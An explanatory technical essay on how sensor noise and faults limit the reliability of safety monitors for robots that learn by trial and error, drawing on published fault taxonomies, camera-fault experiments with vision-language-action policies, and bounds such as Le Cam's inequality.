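# Sensor faults and the trustworthiness of safety monitors for robots that learn in the physical world

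## What a safety monitor does and what it depends on

A safety monitor is an automatic component between a robot's control program and its motors. It reads the robot's sensors and allows, changes or blocks each action the control program proposes. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) lists other names for it, such as "safety kernel" and "safety bag", and gives simplicity as its key characteristic, since a simple device is easier to make reliable.

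Robots that learn particularly need a safety monitor. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward for each result, and gradually favours the actions that led to higher rewards. This training can take place on the physical robot. In *SEVI* (Shithil and Liu, 2026), a robot arm learned to insert a USB connector over three-hour sessions. Without a monitor, the arm caused an average of 56 unsafe events per session, such as pressing too hard or entering forbidden areas of the motherboard. A monitor that could hand control to a separately trained recovery routine reduced the average to 15.

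Fifteen bumps against a circuit board may be acceptable while training a robot arm, but a fall may not be acceptable for a wheeled robot learning to drive on a landing at the top of a staircase. In this example, the robot earns reward for covering ground, and a range sensor measures its distance to the edge with an error whose standard deviation is 5 cm. If the errors follow a bell curve around zero, about two readings in three are within 5 cm of the true distance, and about one in twenty is off by more than 10 cm. Each forward action, including braking, moves the robot 20 cm. The simplest monitor blocks every forward action when the reading is below 20 cm.

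### Why trial and error needs an outside check

A reinforcement learner finds out that an action is bad by taking that action or one similar enough for the result to carry over. This is fine for most mistakes, such as bumping into a wall, because the robot loses some reward and tries something else. It does not work for catastrophes, which are outcomes so bad that the designers will not accept even one, in training or afterwards. A catastrophic action is one that is likely to have such an outcome. The staircase robot, for example, would already have fallen down the stairs by the time it learned from experience not to drive over the edge.

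*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) models the problem mathematically. At each step t, the learner receives an input, chooses an action, and avoids catastrophe with probability μ_t, given that none has happened so far. Its chance of avoiding catastrophe for T steps is the product μ_1 × μ_2 × … × μ_T. A robot with a 99.9 percent chance at every step has about a 37 percent chance of getting through a thousand steps, which take less than two minutes at ten decisions a second. The learner never observes μ_t, only whether a catastrophe has happened, although the paper allows that it might sometimes detect a close call.

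Their solution is to let the learner ask a mentor what to do. In the general case, however, a learner that asks less and less often over time is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor could have avoided one with certainty. For mentors whose behaviour follows a pattern that an ordinary learning algorithm could pick up, Plaut and colleagues give an algorithm whose rate of questions falls towards zero while its chance of avoiding catastrophe approaches the mentor's. But their model assumes that mentor and learner act on the same input. If a faulty sensor makes the edge of a landing look like its middle, a mentor who has only that input gives advice for the middle, and a learner that does almost as well as this mentor still falls.

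A 2016 model from the AI alignment literature formalises learning with catastrophes. Each episode of the robot's activity produces a transcript of its observations and actions. An oracle, in the simplest case a human reviewer, can label any transcript catastrophic or acceptable, and one catastrophic transcript from the real world counts as failure. The designers may consult the oracle before the robot acts, on invented transcripts as well as real ones, so training can begin before the robot first moves. They cannot consult it during an episode, because nobody can review a proposed action in the fraction of a second before the robot takes it. An automatic monitor can be thought of as an attempt to apply the oracle's judgement within that fraction of a second.

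The oracle sees only the recorded observations, though, and cannot see the staircase. Suppose a transcript shows the range sensor reporting 80 cm and the robot driving forward 20 cm. A reviewer would label it blameless, even if the true distance was 10 cm. Every error in the recorded observations passes into the label and then into any monitor that engineers train on it.

In this model, a transcript counts as "catastrophic" only if the robot made a terrible decision given plausible observations. The definition has to depend on decisions because the model assumes that some way of behaving avoids catastrophe whatever the world does, and no behaviour could guarantee that if the oracle judged by outcomes alone. Under this definition, a robot that drives off the edge because of a believable false reading has decided reasonably. The definition is sensible for grading decisions, but it leaves the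 most troublesome sensor errors out of what the designers set out to prevent.

### From the world to the replacement action

A sensor measures the world, the robot estimates the current state from the readings, a safety monitor judges the proposed action, and a replacement action may take over before the robot moves. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) describes the later steps. A monitor computes a safety margin from the current state and the proposed action, a fallback policy supplies an alternative, and an intervention mechanism determines when and how the alternative takes over. That description uses the true state, but a physical robot has only sensor readings.

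Sensor errors fall broadly into noise and faults. Noise is random error that varies from one reading to the next, so the robot can reduce it by averaging many readings. Averaging does not remove the error caused by a sensor fault, such as a value that freezes or slowly drifts. Some errors also depend on what the sensor is pointing at. For example, depth cameras measure transparent objects badly. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) cites an experiment in which the success rate of a two-jawed gripper on such objects rose from 12 to 72 percent when software reconstructed the missing depth.

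The robot uses its sensor readings to compute a state estimate, its best single guess of its true situation. A common method predicts the new state from the last estimate, then corrects the prediction with the latest reading. Suppose the staircase robot's last estimate was 50 cm and its wheels have since turned far enough to move it 10 cm forward, so the prediction is 40 cm. If the sensor now reads 46 cm, the new estimate falls between the two, closer to whichever source the designers rated as more accurate. This method fails when its assumptions are false. Wheels that spin on a polished floor make the prediction wrong, as does a slipping foot on a walking robot whose estimator assumes that planted feet stay still. Estimates also become less accurate with age. At half a metre per second, an estimate that is 0.2 seconds old is off by 10 cm, twice the standard deviation of the sensor.

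Unlike a state estimate, a belief includes uncertainty. It assigns a probability to each possible true state, given all the readings and actions so far. If the robot has a single reading of 30 cm, and every distance was equally likely beforehand, its belief is a bell curve centred on 30 cm, with about a 2 percent probability that the true distance is below 20 cm. A better sensor could give the same estimate with almost no probability below 20 cm. A monitor that receives only the estimate cannot distinguish the two cases.

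The monitor's verdict can be wrong even when the estimate is right. The monitor uses a model to predict what the action will do, and the floor may be more slippery than it is in the model. The monitor may also check the wrong condition. *Physical AI* gives the example of a robot that is still within its permitted area but moving too fast to stop before the boundary, so a check on position alone passes it.

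A safety monitor also depends on having a safe action to substitute for an unsafe one. Stopping is usually a good choice for a slow wheeled robot, but *Safe-ROS* (2025), which describes a separate safety subsystem wrapped around a robot, points out that a robot can stop in a hazardous place. A legged robot that freezes in mid-stride may fall over. *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (2026) therefore trains a monitor to predict whether a humanoid could still stop safely from its present state, and finds the risk higher while the robot picks up or puts down an object than during steady walking. More elaborate fallbacks can also fail, as *SafeExplorer* (2026) acknowledges of the recovery controller it uses to reduce a legged robot's falls during simulated training.

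The fallback often depends on the same sensors as the monitor's verdict, and *Physical AI* warns that one sensing failure can invalidate both. For example, a staircase robot that responds to danger by steering away from the edge must be able to locate it.

### Misses and false blocks

A monitor can make two kinds of error. It can allow a catastrophic action, which is a miss (false negative), or stop a safe one, which is a false block (false positive).

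On the landing, sensor noise alone causes the monitor to miss some unsafe actions and block some safe ones. When the robot is 15 cm from the edge, a forward action would carry it over, but the monitor allows the action if the reading is above 20 cm. That takes an error of more than one standard deviation in the wrong direction, which happens about 16 percent of the time. At 25 cm, the same action is safe, but the monitor blocks it if the reading is below 20 cm, which also happens about 16 percent of the time. A higher threshold reduces misses but increases false blocks, and a lower one does the reverse.

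Shithil and Liu report comparable figures for their learned monitor, counted over whole attempts at the USB task. Under familiar conditions, it missed 18 percent of the unsafe attempts and raised a false alarm on 14 percent of the safe ones. After they added distracting objects and rearranged the cables, the miss rate rose to 43 percent while the false alarm rate fell to 9 percent, so anyone tracking only false alarms would have concluded that the monitor had improved.

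A miss may end in catastrophe, while a false block wastes a moment and denies the learner a piece of experience. False blocks still matter, because a monitor could avoid every miss by blocking every action, and the robot would then never learn to drive. Ferreira and colleagues therefore require a monitor to keep the system available for work as well as out of dangerous states. False blocks are also hard to count. Once the monitor has stopped an action, nobody sees what the action would have done, so the absence of an accident does not show that the alarm was false.

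### Four kinds of monitor

Engineers have built monitors on several principles, which place their trust in different links of the chain.

Checks on the sensors themselves test whether readings arrive on time, agree with one another and match a model's predictions. Many need little computation, but they cannot detect a mistake about the task, such as a robot with working sensors grasping the wrong cup.

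A safety filter changes a proposed action only as much as needed to satisfy a mathematical safety condition, so it might slow the staircase robot where a cruder monitor would stop it. Its guarantee depends on an up-to-date estimate of the robot's state, an accurate model of its motion and enough braking power to carry out the correction.

A shield removes every action that fails a formal safety test, and the robot learns by exploring the actions that remain. The test uses a simplified model of the world, so the protection holds only to the extent that the model is accurate.

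A learned failure detector learns from recorded examples to estimate danger, and raises an alarm when the estimate crosses a threshold. An early, related system is the Blocker, which Saunders and colleagues trained on a human overseer's decisions in 2017. Such a detector can work from camera images, for which nobody can write a simple rule, but it may be less accurate in conditions its training examples did not cover.

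### The assumption of perfect sensing

Ferreira and colleagues observe that traditional safety monitors check a system's decisions but often assume the state estimate is correct. Research on safe learning explicitly made the same assumption.

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), a set of small test environments for learning programs, includes an island navigation task in which a robot must cross a grid of cells to reach a goal. The robot is not waterproof, so stepping into the water breaks it and ends the episode. It receives its exact distance to the nearest water, counted in grid steps, and must keep that distance above zero at all times, even during learning. The exact distance makes much of a monitor's work trivial, because no single step can reach the water from two or more steps away. If the sensor were sometimes wrong by one cell, a reading of two would no longer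 guarantee that the next step was safe.

Leike and colleagues trained two standard learning algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps each. Both learned to reach the goal, but both stepped into the water more than 100 times during training. Neither had a mechanism for using the distance to the water, so both ignored it. This is good evidence that correct information does not protect a learner that cannot act on it. The task contained no incorrect information, so the experiment could not show how a learner that can act on information would fare when that information is wrong.

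*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) analyses monitors built around a function φ(s, a), which equals 1 only when a proof shows that action a is safe in state s. The function may reject safe actions but never accepts an unsafe one. The monitor can replace a rejected action, project it onto the nearest verified one, or mask unverified actions before the learner chooses. All these methods kept the system safe in simulated tests on balancing a pendulum and stabilising a small flying robot. However, the guarantee depends on how well the robot measures s. Krasowski and colleagues assume that the robot observes the full state with bounded precision, and they leave partly hidden states to other methods. A sensor with a known maximum error could meet that condition. The range sensor on the landing does not, because its errors follow a bell curve and so have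 no maximum size, and a frozen sensor can be wrong by any amount.

In *LeanSafeHRC*, Rashid (2026) builds a monitor for factory robots that share a workspace with people, and proves its decision logic correct in Lean, a programming language that checks mathematical proofs by machine. The monitor assigns each situation one of four risk levels and responds with normal operation, reduced speed, a protective stop or an emergency stop. One theorem guarantees that the robot continues normally only if the assessed risk is "safe". The monitor assesses risk from the distance, speed and force values it receives, but Rashid leaves the way sensors produce those values outside the scope of the proof. If the monitor receives a distance of two metres while a worker stands 20 cm from the arm, and the other values are normal, the theorem still holds and the arm keeps moving.

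## How sensors fail and what the robot then does

A false reading of two metres, like the one Rashid's theorem doesn't cover, could come from a broken wire, a dirty lens or a computer that delivers readings late. The cause determines what the wrong readings look like, and so whether anything in the robot can detect them.

*Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) classifies how cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) go wrong. It takes its basic terms from ISO 26262, an international safety standard for vehicle electronics. A fault is an abnormal condition, such as a loose connector. An error is a difference between a measured value and the correct one. A failure is the end of an intended behaviour. Suppose a loose connector makes the range sensor on the landing always report 50 cm. The fault causes no error while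 the robot is 50 cm from the edge, but it does once the robot moves. The monitor fails when it allows an action that carries the robot over the edge.

### Ten kinds of error

The table shows invented readings from the staircase robot as it approaches the edge in 20 cm steps. When the robot is 10 cm from the edge, the monitor should block the next step, but it does so only if the reading is below 20 cm.

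| Error | Reading at 50 cm | Reading at 30 cm | Reading at 10 cm | Verdict at 10 cm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 53 | 26 | 12 | Block |
| Bias of 15 cm | 65 | 45 | 25 | Allow |
| Drift of 5 cm per step | 55 | 40 | 25 | Allow |
| Frozen value | 50 | 50 | 50 | Allow |
| Dropout | 50 | 30 | None | Depends on the program |
| Spike | 50 | 30 | 400 | Allow |
| Delay of one step | 70 | 50 | 30 | Allow |
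| Miscalibration (10 percent too long) | 55 | 33 | 11 | Block |
| Saturation (nothing below 25 cm) | 50 | 30 | 25 | Allow |
| Glare from the floor | 50 | 30 | 120 | Allow |

Seven of the ten examples end in a miss. In most of these examples, the fault makes the distance look too long. A bias of 15 cm in the other direction would cause a false block at 30 cm, where one more step is still safe. The miscalibrated sensor does no harm here, because its 10 percent error shrinks with the distance.

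Noise comes from small random disturbances in a sensor and its electronics, and *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting* (2026) treats some of it as present in every measurement. A bias is a constant offset. *Attention-Fused Staged DWT-LSTM for Fault Diagnosis of Embedded Sensors in Asphalt Pavement* lists ageing parts and deformed packaging among its causes. *Current Status and Prospects of Research on Sensor Fault Diagnosis* reports that a biased sensor makes a robot arm follow its intended path badly and can destabilise its control. Drift is an offset that changes with time. Temperature can cause it in lidar and radar. In *Failure Recognition and Fault Tolerance of an Autonomous Robot*, Ferrell describes how the sensors of Hannibal, a small six-legged robot at MIT, gradually lost their calibration in ordinary use.

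Frozen values can result from hardware, communication or battery defects, as *CAFD* lists them. For dropouts the cause may be as simple as a snagged cable: broken wires were the commonest reason for permanent sensor failure on Hannibal. *Fault-Tolerant Control for System Availability and Continuous Operation* (2025) describes both faults in the wheel-speed sensors of a heavy robot with one formula:

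measured speed = (1 − ε) × true speed + ε × s

The sensor is accurate when ε is 0. When ε is 1, the program receives only s, which is some fixed speed if the sensor is stuck and zero if the signal is lost. A zero reading alone could therefore mean either that the wheel has stopped or that the sensor has failed. The staircase robot uses its wheel speed to predict its next position, so a false zero would make its state estimate lag behind its true position as it moves towards the edge.

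Software can cause spikes. *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting* describes an out-of-range reading that one program stores as a code and another decodes as an extreme number. Delays also often originate outside the sensor, and *Intelligent Fault Detection and Classification Based on Hybrid Deep Learning Methods* classifies them as communication faults.

How much a delay matters depends on how fast things change. Joy (2026), in *Alpha*, gave the planner of a simulated robot arm object positions that were half a second old. The target block was almost still, settling by only 2.5 cm in that time, and the grasp tolerated the difference, though Joy ran only five attempts per setting with each planner. For the staircase robot, moving at half a metre per second, the same lag means an error of 25 cm.

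A miscalibrated sensor measures properly, but the robot converts its readings into the wrong positions or sizes. For example, vibration and heat can shift a camera on its mount, and a camera that has turned by 5 degrees misplaces an object one metre away by about 9 cm. A sensor saturates when the quantity it measures goes beyond its range. *A Survey on Data Quality for Dependable Monitoring in Wireless Sensor Networks* calls this trimming, because readings are correct inside an interval and altered outside it. A force sensor that can measure at most 100 newtons would report 100 while a gripper crushed an object with 300.

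Finally, a working sensor can still give bad readings in some scenes. Glare washes out a camera image, fog scatters a lidar's light, and a glass panel may let that light straight through. Radar can show objects that do not exist when its signal bounces off several surfaces. These are not strictly sensor faults, so a sensor's self-test will find nothing to repair, and a separate standard, ISO 21448, covers the hazards they create. Possenti and colleagues still include them in their classification because they corrupt the readings.

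### Announced and silent faults

*Tureis* (2026), a paper on smart-home sensors, separates faults that shut a sensor down from faults that only make its data wrong. A shutdown is usually an announced fault, because the readings stop or an error code arrives, and a monitor can respond by blocking the robot's movement. A silent fault produces plausible readings and no error signal.

Whether a fault is silent depends partly on what the robot checks. The spike of 400 cm passes the simple monitor on the landing, but a program given the landing's length of three metres could reject it. Frozen values are also often easy to find, because a signal that stops varying stands out in a simple statistical check, and the pavement study leaves them out of its tests for this reason. A range sensor with 5 cm of noise, for example, should hardly ever return exactly the same number ten times in a row. Without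 such a check, each frozen reading looks as good as a healthy one.

Ferrell describes a harder case, in which a sensor indicates that the robot's foot is on the ground when the robot has stepped into a hole. The readings change as they would in a normal step, so checking whether they change would not reveal the fault.

### A black image and a frozen one

A black camera image is obviously wrong, whereas a frozen one looks like ordinary video. *Blackout vs. Freeze* (Suh, Han and colleagues, 2026) compares how the two faults affect a robot arm controlled by π0.5, from Physical Intelligence, or GR00T, from Nvidia. Both are vision-language-action models, neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movement commands. In robotics, a learned program that chooses actions is called a policy. These policies had learned from recorded demonstrations, rather than by trial and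 error, to do the simulated tabletop tasks in the LIBERO benchmark.

One camera showed the whole scene and another sat on the arm's wrist. In each test, one of them went black or froze on the image from the moment the fault began, while the other worked normally. Suh and colleagues trained versions of each model with and without proprioception, the robot's measurements of its own position, which here covered the position and angle of the hand and the positions of its two fingers.

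The table shows the percentage of tasks completed when the fault lasted from the start of the attempt. Each figure comes from 450 attempts.

| Policy | Normal | Scene black | Scene frozen | Wrist black | Wrist frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 with proprioception | 93.1 | 28.9 | 5.8 | 13.1 | 3.6 |
| π0.5 without | 94.4 | 9.1 | 0.2 | 1.8 | 0.0 |
| GR00T with proprioception | 98.7 | 51.6 | 9.3 | 12.2 | 0.0 |
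| GR00T without | 97.1 | 34.4 | 5.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Freezing a camera was worse than blacking it out in every case but one, where the robot never succeeded with either fault. Proprioception helped a good deal when the scene camera went black but much less when it froze.

Suh and colleagues then compared the direction of the movement commands with the direction under normal images, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle and −1 for the opposite direction. With the wrist camera frozen and proprioception available, the median similarity over the first second was 1.00 for π0.5 and 0.99 for GR00T. Between 2.5 and 4 seconds, it fell to −0.10 and 0.07. With the wrist camera blacked out, the similarities for that later period were 0.74 and 0.76. The frozen image is nearly right at first, so the arm moves normally, but it keeps responding to the old scene after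 the scene has changed.

Direction alone does not explain how many tasks the robot completed. When the scene camera failed, the similarity for π0.5 fell to 0.27 under blackout and 0.33 under freezing, yet the robot completed far more tasks under blackout. One difference is that the arm moved less under blackout. The average size of the commands fell from 0.76 to 0.58 under blackout, but only to 0.71 under freezing. Blackout also made the gripper switch between opening and closing more often than usual.

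Even where both faults ruined the task, freezing had worse physical consequences than blackout. Suh and colleagues measured these on one group of ten tasks, with 150 attempts per condition. When the wrist camera failed from the start, π0.5 with proprioception displaced another object by more than 2 cm in 5.3 percent of attempts under blackout and 42.7 percent under freezing. Contact forces stayed above 100 newtons for several steps in none of the blackout attempts and 36 percent of the frozen ones. GR00T exceeded the manufacturer's limit on joint speed in 3.3 percent of attempts under blackout and 82 percent under freezing.

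Failed attempts run longer than successful ones, which leaves more time for accidents and could exaggerate the gap between frozen and blackout attempts. But the gap remains when only the first 105 steps (a little over five seconds) are counted. In those steps, π0.5 displaced other objects in 2 percent of blackout attempts and 23.3 percent of frozen ones.

A camera blackout is sometimes more dangerous than a frozen image. When the wrist camera failed after the gripper had closed, π0.5 without proprioception dropped the object in 28.7 percent of attempts under blackout and 6.7 percent under freezing. For GR00T the figures were 42.7 and 6.7 percent. Freezing probably caused fewer drops because an old image of a closed gripper still supports the right command, which is to keep it closed. With proprioception, the difference between blackout and freezing was too small to be sure of.

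Ten trials per condition on a real WidowX arm partly matched the simulation results. With proprioception, π0.5 put a block in a bowl ten times out of ten with normal images, nine times with a black image from the scene camera and five times with a frozen one. It failed every time the wrist camera had either fault. In two of the nine successes with the black scene image, the arm touched something it should not have, so finishing the task did not mean that the robot had behaved safely. Frozen images tended to push joints towards their limits in simulation, but did not do so consistently on the real arm.

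The working camera compensated surprisingly little. In another simulated test, Suh and colleagues removed the objects from the wrist camera's image only. Success fell below 3 percent for both models, even though the scene camera still showed the objects. A second camera is therefore a backup only if the policy can do the task with that camera alone. These faults each affected one camera, but a lighting outage could darken both at once, which is called a common-cause failure.

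Suh and colleagues tried two remedies. In one, they replaced a camera's image with a black one in 20 percent of the training examples. For π0.5 with proprioception, blacking out the scene camera during training raised success with a frozen scene image from 2.7 to 53 percent, and blacking out the wrist camera raised success with a frozen wrist image from 0 to 30 percent. But without proprioception, blacking out the wrist camera left success at zero when that camera's image froze, and increased the time the arm spent touching the wrong objects.

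The other remedy needed no retraining. A simple detector looked for images that were entirely black or identical to the previous one, and the software replaced them with an average of the model's internal representations of normal images. Under scene freezing, successes for π0.5 rose from 9 to 102 out of 150. Under scene blackout they rose from 34 to 97, but the share of attempts in which the arm displaced other objects also rose, from 6.7 to 13.3 percent. Suh and colleagues suggest that the black image had been suppressing movement, and that the policy may have treated the average as a valid view.

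### Errors the camera cannot see

Cui, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERO-RIG*, kept the LIBERO tasks the same and changed the robot's hardware and set-up in 11 ways, each at five levels of severity. They tested nine vision-language-action models, with 500 attempts per condition. The eight models that ran all the tasks averaged a success rate of 0.932 without any change. At the middle level of severity, moving the scene camera reduced it to 0.448. Random errors in the reported position of the robot's hand, with a standard deviation of 1 cm, reduced it only to 0.931.

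That last figure does not show that position sensors are unimportant, because the errors affected only the report that the policy received. The controller that moved the joints still had the true values. Two of the eight models never pass the report to their neural network, so the errors could not have affected them. X-VLA, which does use the report, fell from 0.976 to 0.777 at the highest error level, where the position error had a standard deviation of 5 cm and the reported angle was also wrong.

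Cui and colleagues checked the explanation on the OpenVLA-OFT model, with 100 attempts per test. Errors of 2 cm in the report to the policy left the success rate at 0.960. The same errors in the controller's estimate made the arm move wrongly, and the success rate fell to 0.470. A real fault in a joint sensor would affect both the report and the estimate, so the figure of 0.931 understates the harm, as Cui and colleagues acknowledge.

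They also compared OpenVLA-OFT with OFT-Plus, a version with additional training on varied images. Averaged over the five levels, the extra training raised the success rate from 0.701 to 0.867 when the scene camera was tilted and from 0.590 to 0.787 when it was in a different position. It made no useful difference when the error left the image unchanged. In one such test, the direction of every movement was rotated by 2 to 25 degrees, as might happen if the robot's record of how the camera and arm line up were wrong. OpenVLA-OFT scored 0.673 and OFT-Plus 0.663. The first image of such an attempt is identical to a normal one, so it contains nothing unusual that the extra training could have helped the robot recognise.

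X-VLA scored 0.968 on the same test. Most of the other models command a change in position, such as 2 cm to the left, and errors in successive changes can add up. X-VLA commands a destination, so each new command may correct the error left by the previous one. Cui and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis, because X-VLA's training also differs from that of the others.

Another test shows the effect of delay on OpenVLA-OFT, which carries out eight commands between camera readings. This takes 0.4 seconds at the normal rate of 20 commands per second. At five commands per second, it takes 1.6 seconds, and each command also moves the arm too far. Success fell to about 10 percent of its normal level. Allowing four times as long for the task raised it to 21 percent, but reading the cameras every 0.4 seconds raised it to 80 percent. Old images therefore caused most of the drop in success for this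 model, even though the objects stayed still.

### When false readings are worse than none

In another model, bad joint-sensor readings did much more harm than bad camera readings. *PredVLA* (Sawada and Kasahara, 2026) describes a very small policy that predicts what its cameras and joint sensors should report next, compares the predictions with the actual readings, and adjusts its internal state to reduce the difference. The readings influence its actions only through this adjustment. Sawada and Kasahara tested the policy by replacing some of the recent readings with readings from an unrelated attempt.

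Replacing half of the visual readings lowered the success rate by less than five percentage points on each of three groups of LIBERO tasks. Replacing only a quarter of the proprioceptive readings lowered it by 5.7 points on one group, 4.4 on another and 49.7 on the third, in which the tasks differ by the object to pick up. Switching off all correction from the sensors reduced success on that third group by only 12.2 points. The policy could do most of those tasks from learned movements alone, and false readings made it deviate from those movements.

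Differences between the tests partly explain the conflict with LIBERO-RIG. Cui and colleagues mostly added random errors around the true position, which tend to cancel out over time, whereas a reading from an unrelated attempt can put the arm in a completely different place. Differences between the models probably matter more. When Cui and colleagues replaced the entire report to OpenVLA-OFT with random or frozen values, its success rate stayed at 0.970, which suggests that it locates the arm by sight. PredVLA, by contrast, makes little use of vision for its corrections. Ignoring visual differences lowered its score by no more than five points on any of the three groups.

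A sensor may also matter only when another one fails. In LIBERO-RIG, π0.5 hardly reacted to errors in the reported hand position while its cameras were working. Suh and colleagues, who trained their own versions of the model, found that proprioception raised its success rate from 9.1 to 28.9 percent when the scene camera was black. The comparison is loose because the models were trained separately, but it is a reason not to call a sensor unnecessary after testing it only while everything else works.

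### From the policy to the monitor

None of these experiments included a safety monitor. They show how policies act on bad readings, so any conclusion about a monitor fed by the same sensors is an inference.

The inference is strongest for frozen readings. If the policy and the monitor share a camera that has frozen, the monitor checks each proposed action against the same outdated image the policy used to choose it. The two will tend to agree, but their agreement is no evidence that the action is safe.

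The tests with unchanged images similarly suggest that a monitor relying on a camera alone could not detect a misaligned arm before the arm moved, however varied its training images had been.

The percentages are less likely to carry over to a monitor, because they come from particular neural networks, and a monitor that compares one number with a threshold has no learned reaction to a black image. Its designers can have it block every movement when a reading is missing, which the policies in these tests could not do. An announced fault would then cause false blocks, while a silent one could still cause a miss, so the difference between the two may matter even more for a monitor than it did for the policies.

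Sensor faults are a concern in other industries too. *Consistency Index-Based Sensor Fault Detection System for Nuclear Power Plant Emergency Situations* warns that delayed, offset or stuck readings can make a plant's automatic safety system malfunction or raise a wrong alarm.

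## Why no monitor can be fully trusted

If the range sensor freezes at 50 cm, the staircase robot gets the same reading when it is 50 cm from the edge and when it is 10 cm away. Driving forward 20 cm is safe from 50 cm but catastrophic from 10 cm. A monitor that allows the action will be wrong at 10 cm, and one that blocks it will be wrong at 50 cm. Better software would not help, because the monitor has no other information about the distance. Deciding at random would not help either, because if the monitor blocks with probability p, its probability of a false block at 50 cm is p and its probability of a miss at 10 cm is 1 − p, which always add up to 1.

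A longer record of readings helps only if it differs between the two positions. Wheel-speed readings, for example, might differ if the robot has them and its wheels have not slipped.

### The two-point bound

Readings from two positions usually overlap without being identical, and the amount of overlap limits how well any monitor can do. Let P be the distribution of readings at a position where the action is safe, and Q the distribution at a position where it is catastrophic. The monitor blocks the action whenever the reading falls in some set B. Its false-block rate is then P(B) and its miss rate is 1 − Q(B), so

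miss rate + false-block rate = 1 − [Q(B) − P(B)]

The total variation distance TV(P, Q) is the largest difference between Q(B) and P(B) that any choice of B can produce. It is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when they never overlap. Therefore

miss rate + false-block rate ≥ 1 − TV(P, Q)

This is the two-point form of Le Cam's inequality. Chen, Guntuboyina and Zhang derive it from a more general result in *On Bayes Risk Lower Bounds* (2014). They state it for the average of the two error rates, which is at least (1 − TV)/2.

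For positions 25 cm and 15 cm from the edge and sensor noise of 5 cm, the best rule blocks when the reading is below the midpoint, 20 cm. The simple monitor on the landing already uses this rule. Its miss rate and false-block rate are each about 0.159, for a total of 0.317. No rule based on a single reading could achieve a lower total at these two positions. Raising the threshold to 25 cm would reduce the miss rate to about 2 percent, but the monitor would then block half of the safe actions at 25 cm.

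The average of 25 independent readings has a standard deviation of 1 cm, so the midpoint is five standard deviations from each position and the sum falls to about six in ten million. But collecting 25 readings at ten per second takes 2.5 seconds. A robot moving at half a metre per second would travel 1.25 metres in that time, so it would have to stand still while the readings are taken.

Now suppose that, with probability 0.001, the sensor froze earlier at a value unrelated to the robot's current position. The frozen readings have the same distribution at both positions, so the total variation distance cannot exceed 0.999 and the sum cannot fall below 0.001.

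| Readings averaged | Lowest possible sum, healthy sensor | Lowest possible sum, sensor frozen with probability 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3173 | 0.3180 |
| 4 | 0.0455 | 0.0465 |
| 9 | 0.0027 | 0.0037 |
| 25 | 0.0000006 | 0.0010 |

A thousand readings would leave the last figure where it is.

The bound applies to the sum of the two error rates, so designers have some choice of which error to accept. If the monitor can recognise a frozen sensor by its repeated readings, it can block every forward action until someone repairs the sensor. Freezing then causes no misses, and the whole 0.001 consists of false blocks.

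Guarding against a silent fault requires blocking many more safe actions. Suppose that at 15 cm the sensor has a 0.001 probability of producing readings exactly like healthy ones from 25 cm. A monitor that allows the action at 25 cm will also allow it in these cases, which gives a miss rate of 0.001. To halve that rate, the monitor would have to block half of all the safe actions at 25 cm.

### Tasks that need less information

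Confusing two states does no harm if the same action is good in both. In *Fundamental Limits for Sensor-Based Robot Control*, Majumdar, Mei and Pacelli (2022) account for this by combining how much information the sensor readings carry about the state with how well the robot could do without a sensor. From these two quantities they calculate an upper limit on the average reward that any control program can earn, however it is built or trained.

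One of the paper's examples is a row of five cells with lava at one end and a goal in the middle. A robot that goes left, right and right again reaches the goal from every starting cell except the lava. This fixed sequence earns an average reward of 3.425 over five steps. The calculated limit with a sensor that gives purely random readings is 3.5, which is close to what a blind robot can achieve. In the landing example, braking is the action that is safe at both 15 cm and 25 cm, so a monitor can always avoid misses by blocking, as long as its designers accept the false blocks.

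In another simulated example, a robot chooses one of ten paths past six randomly placed obstacles, and no fixed choice works well. Its depth sensor measures distance along several rays. The measurement noise has a standard deviation of 30 cm, and each ray has a 5 percent chance of missing an obstacle. With five rays, the calculated upper limit on the probability of avoiding a collision is 0.79. A neural network using 50 rays reached about 0.86, which no program could match with only five.

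These limits depend on an accurate description of the sensor, and Majumdar and colleagues leave inaccurate descriptions to future work. If a robot's sensors can fail in ways the description omits, the true limit would usually be lower than the calculated one.

### How many faulty sensors a robot can tolerate

Extra sensors can settle which of two states is the true one, provided that enough of them work. Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012), in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, worked out how many are enough when the faulty ones can report anything at all. They consider a linear system, whose state x and readings y follow

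x(t+1) = A x(t)

y(t) = C x(t) + e(t)

The matrix A describes how the state changes, and C describes what the sensors measure. The error e(t) is zero for healthy sensors and can take any value for faulty ones. The same sensors stay faulty throughout, but the robot does not know which they are. A system is observable if healthy readings over several steps are enough to work out its state.

The robot can recover its state despite any s faulty sensors if and only if the system stays observable after losing any 2s sensors.

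The landing shows why the number is 2s when only s sensors are faulty. Suppose two range sensors read 50 cm and 10 cm, and one may be faulty. The robot could be at 50 cm with the second sensor broken, or at 10 cm with the first one broken. Each explanation needs only one fault, so the readings don't determine which is true. Removing two sensors would leave none, so the condition fails. With three sensors reading 50, 50 and 10, the robot can only be at 50 cm, because the other explanation needs two faults. Voting among three sensors relies on this. If two sensors may be faulty, four are too few, because they could read 50, 50, 10 and 10.

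The same argument works in general. If only 2s sensors can tell two states apart, half of them could report what they would in one state, and half what they would in the other. Then s faults would explain the readings whichever state is true, and the robot can't tell which one is. So a robot can never correct arbitrary faults in half or more of its sensors.

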